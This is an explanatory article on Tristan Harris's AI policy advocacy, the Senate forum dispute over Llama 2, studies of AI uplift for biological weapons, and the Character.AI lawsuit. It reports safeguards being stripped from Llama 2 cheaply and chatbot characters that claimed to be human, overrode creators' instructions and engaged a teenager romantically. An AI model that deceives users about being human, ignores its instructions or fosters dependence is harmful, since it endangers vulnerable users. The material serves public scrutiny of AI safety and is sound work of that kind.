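# Tristan Harris's AI policy advocacy: the Senate forum, the Character.AI lawsuit and the 2025 TED talk

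## Who is Tristan Harris, and how did he come to AI policy?

Tristan Harris is an American technology ethicist and a co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology (CHT), a US nonprofit that works on the harms of social media and artificial intelligence. A former Google employee, he became known in the 2010s for arguing that phones and social networks exploit weaknesses in human psychology because their makers earn money from attention. In 2023 he turned to AI, and he has since made his case to senators, on television and at TED. He is not an AI researcher, and people listen to him on AI largely because they think he saw the trouble with social media early, so his record on that subject is worth checking.

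### From Google to the Senate

Harris grew up in the San Francisco Bay Area and took up magic as a boy. He told the Senate in *Optimizing for Engagement* (2019) that magic taught him a persuader only needs to know the audience's weaknesses and doesn't have to be cleverer than they are. At Stanford he studied computer science and spent time in the Persuasive Technology Lab, which researched how software changes people's attitudes and habits. In 2007 he founded Apture, a start-up whose software let readers look things up without leaving a web page. Google bought it in 2011, and he ended up working on an email app.

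In February 2013 Harris wrote a 141-slide presentation arguing that Google, Apple and Facebook should feel an enormous responsibility for how much of the day people spend on their phones. He sent it to a few colleagues, and tens of thousands of Google employees eventually looked at it. He became a "design ethicist" at the company, where he thought about how it could use its influence over users ethically. He says he changed little because Google had no incentive to change. He left in December 2015 to start a campaign called Time Well Spent, which grew into CHT in 2018. He co-founded CHT with Randima Fernando and Aza Raskin, the designer usually credited with inventing infinite scroll.

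Harris testified to a Senate Commerce subcommittee in June 2019 and to a Senate Judiciary subcommittee in April 2021, where, according to Fox Business' *Ex-Google employee*, he described the platforms' business model as creating an addicted, outraged and polarised society. Between the two hearings, Netflix released *The Social Dilemma* (2020), a partly dramatised documentary in which former technology workers explain how social media keeps people using it. Harris is its main subject, and it made him famous well beyond Silicon Valley.

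### Why he thinks social media went wrong

The 2019 testimony contains a fairly complete version of his argument. Platforms such as Facebook and YouTube are free to use and sell advertising, so their revenue depends on how much attention they capture. Attention is limited, and a teenager who spends an hour on YouTube can't spend it on Instagram, so each company looks for features that will hold people a little longer than its rivals' do.

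Harris called this competition a "race to the bottom of the brain stem" because he thought each round appealed to a more basic impulse than the last. Early on, companies added pull-to-refresh, which works like a slot machine, and infinite scroll, which removes the natural places to stop. Then follower counts and likes got people hooked on approval from one another. Apps with filters that flatter the user's face beat apps without them because the filtered photos held attention better. Finally, the companies competed on recommendation algorithms, which use a person's past clicks to predict what will keep them watching.

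A company that gave up these techniques on its own would lose users to the companies that kept them. Harris therefore doubts that well-meaning employees, as he once was, can do much, and relies instead on pressure from lawmakers, shareholders, advertisers and the press. For the same reason, he treats addiction, teenage depression, false news and political polarisation as products of a single system, which he named "human downgrading". In 2019 he proposed holding platforms to the kind of legal duty that a lawyer or therapist owes a client, arguing that platforms know far more about their users than their users know about them.

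This is a plausible account of how companies behave, and the economics is fairly ordinary, but it can be pushed too far. In January 2018 Facebook announced that it had cut the time people spent on the site by roughly 50 million hours a day, mostly by showing fewer viral videos, and Mark Zuckerberg, its chief executive, borrowed Harris's phrase "time well spent" to explain why. A dominant company can evidently give up some attention. Harris needs only the weaker claim that no company can give up very much for very long while its competitors keep pursuing it, and a single cut by a very profitable company does not refute that.

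His claims about how all this affects people are less well supported. In his testimony, for example, he asserts that algorithms have "already taken control of two billion people's thoughts", and his evidence is that people watch more than a billion hours of YouTube a day. Hours watched are evidence of YouTube's popularity but not of control over viewers' thoughts.

### The AI Dilemma

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) says on its page about *The AI Dilemma* that people inside the AI industry came to it with their worries in the spring of 2023. Harris and Raskin responded with a talk of that name, which CHT dates to 9 March 2023, five days before OpenAI released GPT-4. CHT counts 3.6 million views and says the talk led to briefings for state governors. Later that month, Harris, Raskin and the historian Yuval Noah Harari argued in a *New York Times* op-ed that the race to dominate the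 market should not determine how fast companies release AI, according to Fortune (2023).

The talk rests on three rules about technology:

1. Anyone who invents a new technology uncovers a new class of responsibilities. Nobody needed a legal right to privacy until mass-produced cameras arrived, or a right to be forgotten until computers could remember everything.
2. If the technology confers power, it starts a race.
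3. If the racers do not coordinate, the race ends in tragedy, because no single one of them can stop it.

In Harris and Raskin's account, social media was humanity's "first contact" with AI, through algorithms that choose what people see, and humanity lost. "Second contact" was with AI that creates things, above all large language models, which are trained on huge amounts of text to predict the next words and can therefore answer questions and hold conversations. Harris and Raskin wanted action before these models became as entangled in politics, childhood and the economy as social media had.

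Harris and Raskin worried that developers did not understand what they were releasing. As models grew, they gained abilities that nobody had predicted, such as arithmetic or answering questions in Persian. The developers' main protection was safety training, which teaches a model to refuse harmful requests. Harris and Raskin compared it to training a dog with a clicker and doubted that the lesson would last once the trainer left the room. They also complained about Meta, Facebook's parent company, which had just offered a language model to researchers through a perfunctory form and seen it leak onto the internet within days. Four months later, Meta deliberately released Llama 2 as an open-weight model, publishing its trained parameters (the numbers that determine what it does) so that anyone could run and change it, and Harris took the matter to the Senate.

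Harris's argument about social media applies only partly to AI. Harris argued that Facebook's feed did damage because engineers had designed it to maximise engagement, but he and Raskin conceded in the talk that the new models were not optimising for anything in particular. Companies are still in a race, now to release models quickly. The old argument applies almost unchanged to chatbots that act as friends or partners, among which Harris and Raskin predicted a "race to intimacy". They showed that when Raskin, posing as a 13-year-old girl, told Snapchat's new chatbot about a planned trip with a man 18 years older, it suggested candles and music. A year and a half later, CHT was helping with a lawsuit over a companion chatbot and a teenager's death.

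Their request was modest compared with what followed. They wanted companies to slow the public release of large language models, not to stop research, and to show that their models were safe, as makers of drugs and aircraft must. They also relayed a proposal that a company should pay for the damage if its model leaked and somebody misused it. This resembles product liability, the law that holds manufacturers and sellers responsible for harm caused by defective products. They answered the objection that a slower America would lose to China by arguing that Chinese developers mostly followed American ones and learned from openly released models, so slower releases would slow both countries. That argument holds only as long as Chinese labs follow American ones.

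In their talk, Harris and Raskin called the "AGI apocalypse" a real concern but not their subject. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means AI that matches people across most intellectual work, and many researchers fear that such a system could escape human control. Harris only later began discussing AI that schemes against its makers. Even so, the two opened with the statistic that half of AI researchers put the chance of human extinction through failure to control AI at 10% or more. Only 162 people had answered that question in the 2022 survey it came from, but the statistic has held up better than such a small sample would suggest. When Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in 2023, between 38% and 51% of them, depending on the wording, gave at least a 10% chance to outcomes as bad as extinction.

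The forecast that 2024 would be "the last human election" looks much worse. The side with more computing power was supposed to win after that, but nobody has shown that computing power has decided any national election since.

### Was he right about social media?

Harris was largely right about what the companies were doing. Andrew Guess and colleagues tested the effects of the algorithm directly in an experiment published in *Science* in 2023. During the 2020 US election campaign, they replaced the algorithmic feed of some consenting Facebook and Instagram users with posts in chronological order. Those users spent much less time on both platforms, as Harris's argument implies. His argument also implies that they should have become less polarised, but after three months their political views were no less polarised than those of users who kept the algorithmic feed. Three months may be too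 short to see a change, and changing one person's feed cannot undo whatever the feeds have done to a whole society.

Teenage mental health is the part of Harris's warning that has mattered most in politics. He told the Senate, without giving a source, that high depressive symptoms among girls aged 13 to 18 rose by 170% between 2010 and 2017. The national school survey run by the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a different measure and shows a much smaller rise over roughly the same period. The share of high-school girls reporting persistent sadness or hopelessness grew by about a seventh, from 36% in 2011 to 41% in 2017, and reached 57% in 2021.

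Researchers still dispute whether social media caused the rise. Amy Orben and Andrew Przybylski (2019) analysed surveys of more than 350,000 adolescents and found that use of digital technology accounted for at most 0.4% of the variation in their well-being. An average like that can hide serious harm to a minority, and a correlation doesn't show the direction of cause. Luca Braghieri, Ro'ee Levy and Alexey Makarin (2022) came closer to establishing cause by using Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened after it arrived, by about a fifth as much as it does after losing a job. This is probably the best single piece of evidence on Harris's side, but it fits poorly with the mechanism he proposes, because early Facebook had no like button and, for most of that period, no news feed. The researchers attributed the decline to students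 comparing themselves unfavourably with their friends.

A committee of the US National Academies of Sciences, Engineering, and Medicine reviewed the research in 2023 and concluded that it did not support the claim that social media changes adolescents' health across the whole population. The psychologist Candice Odgers made the point more sharply in *Nature* in 2024, in a review of *The Anxious Generation*, Jonathan Haidt's book blaming phones and social media for the rise. She wrote that when studies follow teenagers over time and find a link, it is often because young people who are already struggling use the platforms more or differently. I tentatively conclude that social media harms some young people, that the average effect is small, and that nobody has shown that it explains most of the increase.

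American courts have been harder on the companies. In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury decided the first case of its kind to reach trial, brought by a 20-year-old woman who said she had become addicted to social media as a child. The jury found that negligence by Meta and YouTube was a substantial factor in harming her, as ABC News reported in *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction* (2026). It awarded $3 million in damages and recommended another $3 million in punitive damages. US law shields platforms from responsibility for what their users post, so her lawyers attacked design features such as autoplay, which Harris had focused on years before. Both companies have appealed.

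Then in August Meta agreed to settle with nearly every state. The company will pay at least $12.1 billion over ten years, and a further $5 billion if other major platforms adopt comparable protections for young people, according to the Washington Examiner's *Meta agrees to pay up to $17.1 billion* (2026). Meta also accepted limits on teenagers' late-night access and daily use while denying the allegations, according to Bansal and Hendrix's *What's in Meta's Teen Social Media Settlement* (2026). The deal still needed a court's approval when the California Attorney General announced it in *Attorney General Bonta Secures Transformative $17 Billion Settlement with Meta* (2026). It does not resolve thousands of suits by individuals and school districts, according to EPIC's *Meta Reaches $18 Billion Settlement with States over Youth Social Media Harms* (2026).

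The conditional $5 billion is the best support for Harris's argument in the litigation. A platform that shuts teenagers out at night risks losing them to a competitor that doesn't, and Meta was apparently willing to pay more if its competitors accepted the same limits.

The next Los Angeles trial ended before a second jury could give its view. Meta settled with both teenage plaintiffs, the second just after jury selection began, according to Claims Journal's *Meta Settles With Teen During Trial* (2026). Snap, the last defendant, settled on 2 November, according to Reuters's *Snap settles with two teens during trial* (2026). Settlements show what a company will pay to avoid a verdict. The March jury decided what happened to one woman, and its finding cannot explain why depression rose among millions of girls.

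Harris, then, was early and mostly right about the incentives, and he claimed more about their effects than anyone had established. His account of why AI companies race deserves a hearing on the strength of that record. His factual claims about AI need checking one at a time, and three episodes offer the chance:

- September 2023: at the first AI Insight Forum, a closed Senate session on AI, Harris and Zuckerberg dispute the dangers of Llama 2.
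- October 2024: Megan Garcia sues the chatbot company Character.AI over the death of her teenage son, with support from CHT.
- April 2025: Harris gives a TED talk, "Why AI is our ultimate test and greatest invitation", and a wider campaign follows.

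## What did Harris and Zuckerberg dispute at the Senate forum, and who was right?

Harris told the first AI Insight Forum that his team had cheaply stripped the safeguards from Llama 2, and that the model had given instructions for making a biological weapon. Zuckerberg replied that anyone could find the same information online. Harris was right about the safeguards. Zuckerberg was probably right that Llama 2 offered little more than a search engine, but only because the models of 2023 were weak, and his reply is less convincing for newer models.

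### The forum

Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, thought ordinary committee hearings were not enough for AI. He and three other senators, Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young, planned a series of forums, which eventually numbered nine. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) counts 22 guests at the first, on 13 September 2023. Around 60% came from prominent technology companies, among them Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Sam Altman of OpenAI, and the rest included union leaders, civil rights advocates and researchers. Each guest had three minutes to speak on a topic of their choice, according to *Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk and Bill Gates huddle for hours* (Jalonick and O'Brien, 2023). When Schumer asked whether the government should intervene in AI, every guest raised a hand, but they disagreed about what it should do.

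Schumer invited all 100 senators to the forum, and more than 65 came, but he closed it to the public and most of the press. Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that senators could not ask questions during the three-hour morning session, according to a Washington Post report carried by the Press Herald. Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, stayed away from what he called a "giant cocktail party for big tech". Schumer answered that senators needed to hear from experts on a highly technical subject, and compared the process to the one that had produced a large semiconductor law the year before, according to Fortune (2023).

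The argument over Llama 2 supports Warren and Hawley's objection to holding the forum in private. At a public hearing, a senator could have asked Harris what the model had written and who had checked it, and a transcript would record his answer. Instead, there are several conflicting accounts, most of them from anonymous sources.

### What people say happened

Harris and Zuckerberg have both described the exchange, so it certainly took place. Zuckerberg gave his account about a week later, without naming Harris, in an interview for The Verge's *Mark Zuckerberg on Threads, the future of AI, and Quest 3* (2023). In the Center for Humane Technology's podcast episode *Inside the First AI Insight Forum in Washington* (2023), Harris and Aza Raskin discussed what it was like to criticise Meta's model in front of Zuckerberg.

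Most of the detail comes from anonymous witnesses. The Washington Post spoke to two people familiar with the meeting. A week later, Kali Hays and Bryan Metzger of Business Insider spoke to two senators who were present and one other person. Politico returned to the story in March 2024 with "Inside the shadowy global battle to tame the world's most dangerous technology", and Benzinga retold Politico's version in *Zuckerberg's Takedown Of Meta AI Bioweapon Access Claims*.

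| Account | What Harris said | What Zuckerberg replied |
|---|---|---|
| Washington Post, in the Press Herald | $800 and a few hours removed the safeguards, and the model gave instructions for a biological weapon | Anyone can find that on the internet |
| Business Insider | The model gave a detailed guide to making anthrax | The guide is on YouTube |
| Zuckerberg, in The Verge | Engineers removed the safeguards in several days, and the model answered a question about anthrax | It is on the first page of Google's results |
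| Politico, as retold by Benzinga | Meta's lax safeguards could help people make biological weapons | He found the same information with a Google search, and people laughed |

All four accounts report that Harris said Llama 2 could help somebody make a biological weapon, and that Zuckerberg said the information was already public. The accounts differ on how long the work took and which website Zuckerberg named, though he may have named both. Business Insider reports that Harris answered that YouTube carries no such guides, and that even if it did, they would not be as detailed as what Llama 2 gave.

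The live Google search is the least certain part of the account. It surfaced six months after the event, and Zuckerberg left it out when he told the story himself, although he would have had good reason to mention it if it had won him a laugh.

The witnesses also disagree about how people in the room received the exchange. One senator told Business Insider that it was one of the few moments that caught people's attention, while Politico's anonymous official said it "wasn't the slam dunk Harris thought it would be". Both accounts could be true, since dozens of people were there and may have reacted differently. According to Business Insider, nobody followed up and the meeting moved on to the next speaker.

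### Did Llama 2 make a weapon easier to build?

Harris's demonstration combined three claims: that people can remove the safeguards cheaply, that the answers were accurate enough to use, and that they gave more help than a web search. The first is not in dispute, because Zuckerberg conceded it to The Verge, and that autumn Pranav Gade and colleagues reported removing the safeguards from a version of Llama 2 for under $200.

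Harris does not cite an expert's assessment of Llama 2's answers in any of the accounts, so the answers may have been wrong. A model without safety training will answer almost anything, and someone who knows no biology would struggle to tell a wrong answer from a right one. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, said at the same forum that GPT-4's good marks in the medical school entrance exam did not make it fit for medical use, and that somebody would have to evaluate it in that setting. A model's ability to help someone make biological weapons needs the same kind of evaluation.

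Researchers use "uplift" to mean how much better people do at a task with an AI model than with ordinary resources such as internet search. Zuckerberg asked for this comparison when he told The Verge that what matters is the "incremental risk". He was right to ask for it, but finding a page about anthrax in five seconds does not settle the question, because an easily found page can leave out the difficult parts.

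Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, told a Senate subcommittee in July 2023, seven weeks before the forum, that some steps in making a biological weapon required knowledge that people could not get from Google or textbooks. He said that the AI tools of the time could fill in some of those steps, but incompletely and unreliably, and that systems might fill in all of them within two or three years. If Amodei was right, Zuckerberg was wrong to suggest that Google already had everything, and Harris had little reason to think that Llama 2 could supply the missing knowledge. Llama 2 was well behind the best models of the time. On a widely used test of knowledge across 57 subjects, its largest version scored 69% and GPT-4 scored 86%.

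Anjali Gopal and colleagues (2023) came closest to testing Harris's claim directly. At a hackathon, they had participants pose as malicious users and question both the ordinary Llama 2 and a version without safeguards. They concluded that the altered version gave some participants nearly all the key information needed to obtain a dangerous virus. But they had no comparison group using only a search engine, so they could not answer Zuckerberg's objection.

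Two studies published in January 2024 did have such a group:

- Christopher Mouton, Caleb Lucas and Ella Guest of RAND, a US research organisation, had 12 teams of three people plan a biological attack on paper over seven weeks. Some teams had only the internet and others also had one of two language models. Experts then scored the plans, and found no statistically significant difference in how viable they were. None of the plans was much good.
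- OpenAI randomly assigned 50 biologists with doctorates and 50 students to work with the internet alone or with GPT-4 as well. The biologists used a version that did not refuse dangerous questions. On a ten-point scale of accuracy, GPT-4 raised the biologists' average by 0.88 and the students' by 0.25, and neither gain was statistically significant.

These studies are small and could easily have missed a modest effect. Still, if GPT-4 without refusals gave trained biologists no clear advantage, the much weaker Llama 2 is unlikely to have given one to an amateur. Zuckerberg therefore had the stronger case about Llama 2, the model they were arguing about.

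### Does his answer still work?

That argument is much weaker for later models. In April 2025 Jasper Götting and colleagues published a test of practical questions about virology lab work. Expert virologists averaged 22% on questions chosen to suit their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored 44%. Any flaws in Llama 2's answers are therefore no reason to assume that a leading model's answers are nonsense now.

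A month later Anthropic published a trial of its Claude Opus 4 model. Participants, roughly eight to ten per group, had up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with basic internet resources averaged 25% on the graders' marking scheme, and those who also had Claude without its safeguards averaged 63%. Anthropic said it could not rule out that the model needed stronger protection, and released it with tighter filters and better security against theft of its weights. OpenAI took similar precautions with its ChatGPT agent in July, but said it had no definitive evidence that the system could help a novice cause severe biological harm. Anthropic kept the stricter protections for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

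The companies were being cautious under uncertainty, and their decisions do not prove that an amateur could now succeed. Two larger trials published in February 2026 suggest how much harder it is to carry out a plan than to write a good one. Chen Bo Calvin Zhang and colleagues gave novices biology problems to solve at a computer, and those with language models were about four times as accurate as those with only the internet. Shen Zhou Hong and colleagues instead put 153 novices in a real laboratory for eight weeks during the summer of 2025. Of the people with AI, 5.2% completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6% of those with only the internet, though the AI group did somewhat better on four of the five individual tasks. From the pooled results, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the plausible range ran from 0.74 to 2.62,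 so AI might have helped a good deal or slightly hindered them.

Hands-on skill was evidently still a serious obstacle in 2025. The laboratory trial is the best evidence for Zuckerberg's side, but it tested models from mid-2025, and those of late 2026 are far more capable. It is reasonable to accept that today's leading models often give accurate answers and beat a web search for planning and solving problems on paper, but it is unproven whether they get a novice through the laboratory work.

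The new protections don't carry over to open-weight models because they depend on the company keeping the model on its own servers. Anthropic can filter what people ask Claude and close accounts, but a company can do neither once it publishes a model's weights. Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in October 2025 that open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by about three months on average. The estimate covers general ability, not biology specifically. If the gap in biology is similar, a closed model's safeguards would delay public access to dangerous capabilities by a few months, and the dispute between Harris and Zuckerberg would matter more for later open-weight models than for Llama 2.

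Before OpenAI published the weights of its gpt-oss models in August 2025, Eric Wallace and colleagues at the company trained the larger one to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology. It remained less capable than o3, which OpenAI had already judged to be below its threshold for high risk, and it was at most slightly more dangerous than open models that anyone could already download. This is a much better test than checking whether the released version refuses dangerous requests, and it addresses both Harris's point about removable safeguards and Zuckerberg's point about incremental risk.

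### The case for openness

Zuckerberg (2023), in *Mark Zuckerberg's Remarks at AI Forum*, gave reasons for releasing Llama 2 that were unrelated to anthrax. He argued that America should set the technical standard for the world, and noted that the next leading open model came from Abu Dhabi. He also said that Meta could build in safeguards, that openness makes software more secure because more people look for flaws, and that free access helps small businesses compete. Six days later, Yann LeCun (2023), then Meta's chief AI scientist, made much the same case to the Senate Intelligence Committee in *Testimony of Yann LeCun*, and added that not every model should be open.

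The argument about access is strong. Llama 2 gave start-ups and universities a capable model they could not have afforded to train. Because Meta had published the weights, outsiders such as Gade's and Gopal's teams could also test the model for dangers.

Zuckerberg's security argument is weaker. He compared open models to a Mac, which receives a patch when somebody finds a flaw. But a person who wants a dangerous model will not install the patch, and Meta cannot recall copies already downloaded. He also told The Verge that safeguards work if removing them takes engineers several days, because a wrongdoer would rather use Google. But only one team has to remove them, and it can then post the altered model for everyone else.

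Zuckerberg also warned that companies selling access to closed models were "talking their book" when they called open ones dangerous. This is a fair reason to be careful with testimony from Amodei or Altman, but it doesn't apply to Harris, who had no model to sell. Meta had its own interests too. Zuckerberg acknowledged that giving software away cost Meta little, because it had no cloud business, and that Meta gained from other people's improvements.

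Harris's best reply, which did not depend on biology, was that Meta had "unilaterally decided for the whole world what was 'safe,'" as he put it in a statement reported by the Washington Post. This accurately describes what happened. Zuckerberg described an intense debate and a rigorous process, including tests by outsiders, but Meta made the decision. In June, a letter (US Senate, 2023) had asked him how the company assessed the risks of the first LLaMA, which had leaked. Meta released Llama 2 the following month, and no law required it to persuade anybody first.

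It is harder to say who should decide instead. Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal wanted licences for high-risk AI. Altman suggested evaluating models one by one, and accepted that some future ones should stay closed. A licence would protect against one company's bad judgement, but it could leave a few large firms in control of AI, a danger that Harris later called "Lock It Down". And if only American companies needed licences, foreign developers could still publish comparable models, the same problem of competitive pressure that Harris had described among social media companies.

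Zuckerberg has since moved somewhat closer to his critics' position. He had told the forum that Meta would reconsider openness if its systems came close to superintelligence, meaning AI well beyond human ability. By July 2025 he was saying that Meta had to be careful about what it released (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’*). That year Meta also promised to stop developing any model that reached a critical level of risk it could not reduce. Bernie Sanders later quoted this promise to Zuckerberg in a US Senate letter calling for a pause.

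In August 2026 Zuckerberg said that Meta would resume releasing some open models, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). He still argues that wide access is the best defence against many dangers, including cyberattacks. But he now treats biology differently. Rather than saying that people can just Google the information, he says that governments and other institutions should coordinate on the responsible deployment of advanced models, according to the Washington Examiner's *Zuckerberg frames AI superintelligence as the great democratizer*.

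### What came of the forums

Both parts of the dispute got a more serious hearing at Schumer's later sessions, which far fewer senators attended. Guests discussed open models and national security on 24 October and biological weapons on 6 December. The December guests included Rocco Casagrande, executive chairman of the biosecurity consultancy Gryphon Scientific. More than 65 senators had attended the session with Musk and Zuckerberg, but Miller lists only two, besides the hosts, who attended any part of the December one.

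In May 2024 Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young published their conclusions as a "roadmap" for AI policy. They called for at least $32 billion a year in federal spending on AI research outside defence and left most of the lawmaking to Senate committees. They proposed no rule on the question Harris had raised, but encouraged the committees to investigate how the consequences of releasing a model openly differ from those of keeping it closed.

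Schumer had hoped to pass bipartisan legislation within a year of the first forum, but that Congress ended in January 2025 without passing a general AI law. The executive branch took a position on open-weight models outside the forums. In July 2024 the Commerce Department's National Telecommunications and Information Administration advised the government to monitor the models' risks but found too little evidence to justify restricting them. A year later the Trump administration's AI Action Plan encouraged developers to release them.

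## What did Harris's organisation do in the Character.AI lawsuit, and what did the case decide?

CHT advised the lawyers for Megan Garcia, a Florida mother who sued the chatbot company Character.AI after her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer III, died by suicide. Harris himself played a small part. The case settled before trial, so no court decided whether the app was defective or whether it caused Sewell's death. But a judge had already ruled that Garcia could sue over the app's design under product liability law. Some of the same lawyers have since brought similar claims against OpenAI.

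### The lawsuit

Garcia sued in federal court in Orlando on 23 October 2024, according to Tech Policy Press' *Megan Garcia v. Character Technologies, Et Al*. CHT dates the suit to November, perhaps because her lawyers filed an amended complaint on 9 November. The defendants were Character Technologies (which runs the Character.AI app), its founders Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas, and Google. Her suit, brought by lawyers from the Tech Justice Law Project and the Social Media Victims Law Center, was the first wrongful-death suit against an AI chatbot company, according to Tech Justice Law's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Google, and Character AI co-founders*.

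Character.AI lets people have ongoing conversations with fictional characters, imitations of celebrities and characters they create. Judge Anne Conway of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025) summarised Garcia's account of what happened to Sewell. He began using the app in April 2023 and talked mostly to characters from *Game of Thrones*. Some of the conversations were romantic or sexual. He grew withdrawn, left his school basketball team and did worse in class. His parents took him to a therapist, who diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. The therapist did not know about Character.AI and blamed social media. Sewell was messaging one of the characters shortly before he died in February 2024.

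Garcia's account of Google is relevant to Harris's theory of why companies race. She alleged that Shazeer and De Freitas built LaMDA, a conversational model, at Google, and that the company refused to release it in 2021, citing its safety and fairness policies. They left that November and launched Character.AI about a year later. In August 2024 Google licensed the start-up's technology in a $2.7 billion deal and rehired them. If this is right, one company's caution achieved little, because its engineers could leave, build the product elsewhere and return.

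### What CHT and Harris did

The Center for Humane Technology (CHT) was an "expert consultant" to Garcia's lawyers, according to its *Litigation Case Study*. It was neither a party to the case nor one of her law firms. CHT taught the lawyers how the technology worked and researched Character.AI's design and the psychological risks of similar chatbots. It also helped shape the argument that the race to build AGI had led Character.AI to release an app with few safeguards. CHT presented the case to policymakers, including the European Commission and a conference for state attorneys general.

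Garcia started the case herself. Meetali Jain, director of the Tech Justice Law Project, said that Garcia emailed her about two months after Sewell's death. Jain had been expecting a case in which generative AI harmed a child, and within minutes she recognised Garcia's as one.

Jain told this story to Harris, who interviewed her and Camille Carlton, the Center for Humane Technology's policy director, for the center's podcast episode *What Can We Do About Abusive AI Companions Like Character.AI?*, released on 7 November 2024. The interview is the clearest example of something Harris did for the case personally. He urged listeners to read the complaint and presented Character.AI as the "race to intimacy" that he and Raskin had predicted. He argued that a start-up that has to justify a billion-dollar valuation will try whatever keeps people talking, including flattery, sexual conversation and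 false claims of expertise. He also asked whether Sewell might have been vulnerable anyway, and Jain accepted that there may have been other factors in his life.

Harris's explanation is plausible, but the incentive is weaker than it was for social media companies, which rely on advertising. Character.AI was free to use, with an optional subscription at $9.99 a month, and every reply cost money to compute, so a heavy user could easily lose the company money. Jain answered that young people's private conversations were valuable as training data. That may be true, and heavy use may also have impressed investors, but neither is as dependable as advertising revenue.

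Harris also said that the AI was "autonomously discovering strategies" to keep people from forming other relationships. The evidence in the case doesn't establish this. One character did ask Sewell to stay faithful to her, but a model trained on enough romantic fiction might write that line because jealous lovers are common there. Jain said her team did not know what data the company had used.

### Why the suit attacked the app's design

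American courts rarely hold anyone liable for words that led someone else to do harm. The First Amendment protects speech, and courts generally do not treat words or ideas as products. Families had already lost cases over violent video games, films and Dungeons & Dragons books. AEI's *Free Speech or Culpable Conduct* quotes the defendants pointing out that courts had dismissed such claims even when the speech allegedly led a child to suicide.

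Garcia's lawyers therefore argued that the danger lay in how the company had built the app. A claim of strict product liability would not require them to prove that anyone had been careless, but they would have to prove that:

1. The app was a product and not merely a service or a collection of ideas.
2. Its design was defective, which in Florida generally means less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect.
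3. The defect caused Sewell's death.

They complained that the app did not check users' ages, had no way to report problems and did not let users exclude indecent content. It also made the characters seem human. The characters stuttered, displayed typing dots and often insisted they were real people. Carlton told Harris that a character might apologise for a slow reply by saying it had been having dinner.

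Jain's team tested characters it had created with explicit instructions to avoid anything sexual, and she said that the model overrode those instructions within minutes. If so, the company's training mattered more than the user's instructions, which would weaken a defence that blamed the users who created many of the characters.

An app's design is hard to separate from its words when its whole purpose is to produce words. An age check is clearly a design feature, because it works the same way whatever the characters write. A warning that appears when somebody mentions suicide is nearly as clear, and Jain said she had found none in the conversations available to her. But when a character claims to be human, the design consists of the words themselves. The complaints about age checks and missing warnings were therefore legally stronger than the complaint about human-like characters, which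 CHT emphasised most.

### What the judge decided

All the defendants asked Conway to dismiss the case. At that stage a judge assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and asks only whether they would support a legal claim. Conway ruled in an order filed on 21 May 2025.

| Issue | Conway's answer |
|---|---|
| Is the app a product? | Yes, so far as the claims concern defects in the app and not ideas or expressions within it |
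| Is the chatbots' output speech? | Left open |
| Can the company rely on its users' right to receive speech? | Yes |
| Can Garcia pursue Google? | Yes, as the maker of a component and for aiding Character Technologies |
| Does the court have power over the founders? | Left open, and they could object again after 90 days |
| Negligence, failure to warn, deceptive practices and unjust enrichment | Garcia could proceed |
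| Intentional infliction of emotional distress | Dismissed, partly because the conduct was directed at Sewell and not at his mother |

Conway wrote that she was "not prepared to hold" that the chatbot's output was speech "at this stage", which left the company free to make a better argument later. Her ruling that the app was a product covered only the claims about its design. News reports such as Mealey's *Judge* (2025) overstated the decision as a ruling that chatbots are products and that their output is not protected speech. Tech Justice Law goes further and wrongly says Conway concluded that chatbot output lacks the human intent needed for speech.

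Character Technologies had compared its characters to those in video games, which the First Amendment protects. Conway replied that the company had to explain *how* they were alike, and that it had never explained why words strung together by a language model are speech. She drew on a 2024 opinion by Justice Amy Coney Barrett, who wondered whether a company that leaves content decisions to an AI has made any expressive choice of its own.

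Supporters of free speech criticised the ruling. FIRE's *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc* calls the judge's analysis "cursory", and the law professor Eric Goldman, in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*, mocked the phrase "at this stage". The developers' lawyers had warned of a "chilling effect" on the industry, according to a report carried by MTSU's Free Speech Center. These critics have a point, because if chatbot output had no constitutional protection, a state could forbid chatbots to criticise its governor, and users would lose something valuable whether or not a human had written the criticism.

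But Garcia did not need such a broad rule. Even if the characters' words are speech, a company may still have to check its users' ages. In June 2025 the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires pornographic websites to check ages, even though adults have a right to view much of what those sites publish.

Conway did not rule on Section 230 either, the law that shields platforms from responsibility for their users' posts. *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment* (Stan, 2026) reports that courts have rejected that defence for chatbots, but the *Garcia* order cannot be cited as support for this.

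Google argued that it had neither made nor distributed the app, but Conway let the claims against it proceed because Garcia alleged that Google had contributed technology, supplied computing power tailored to Character.AI's needs, and known of the dangers from its own researchers' work on LaMDA. If other courts followed Conway, a large company could not escape liability simply by leaving a risky product to a smaller partner.

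The judge refused for the time being to dismiss the founders, Shazeer and De Freitas, from the case, and gave Garcia time to gather evidence that the court had jurisdiction over them. CHT's account of the order is less reliable on this point. CHT says that she "pierced the corporate veil", which would have made the founders personally liable for what their company did.

### The settlement

Garcia agreed to settle with all the remaining defendants in January 2026. The defendants also settled four other cases in New York, Colorado and Texas, and the terms were not immediately available, according to Duffy's *Character.AI and Google agree to settle lawsuits over teen mental health harms*. The court dismissed Garcia's suit and gave the parties 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide*.

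The case settled before a jury could weigh the evidence on defect or causation, or an appeal court could review what Conway had said about products, speech or Google. Other judges may find her reasoning persuasive, but an order from one district court does not bind them.

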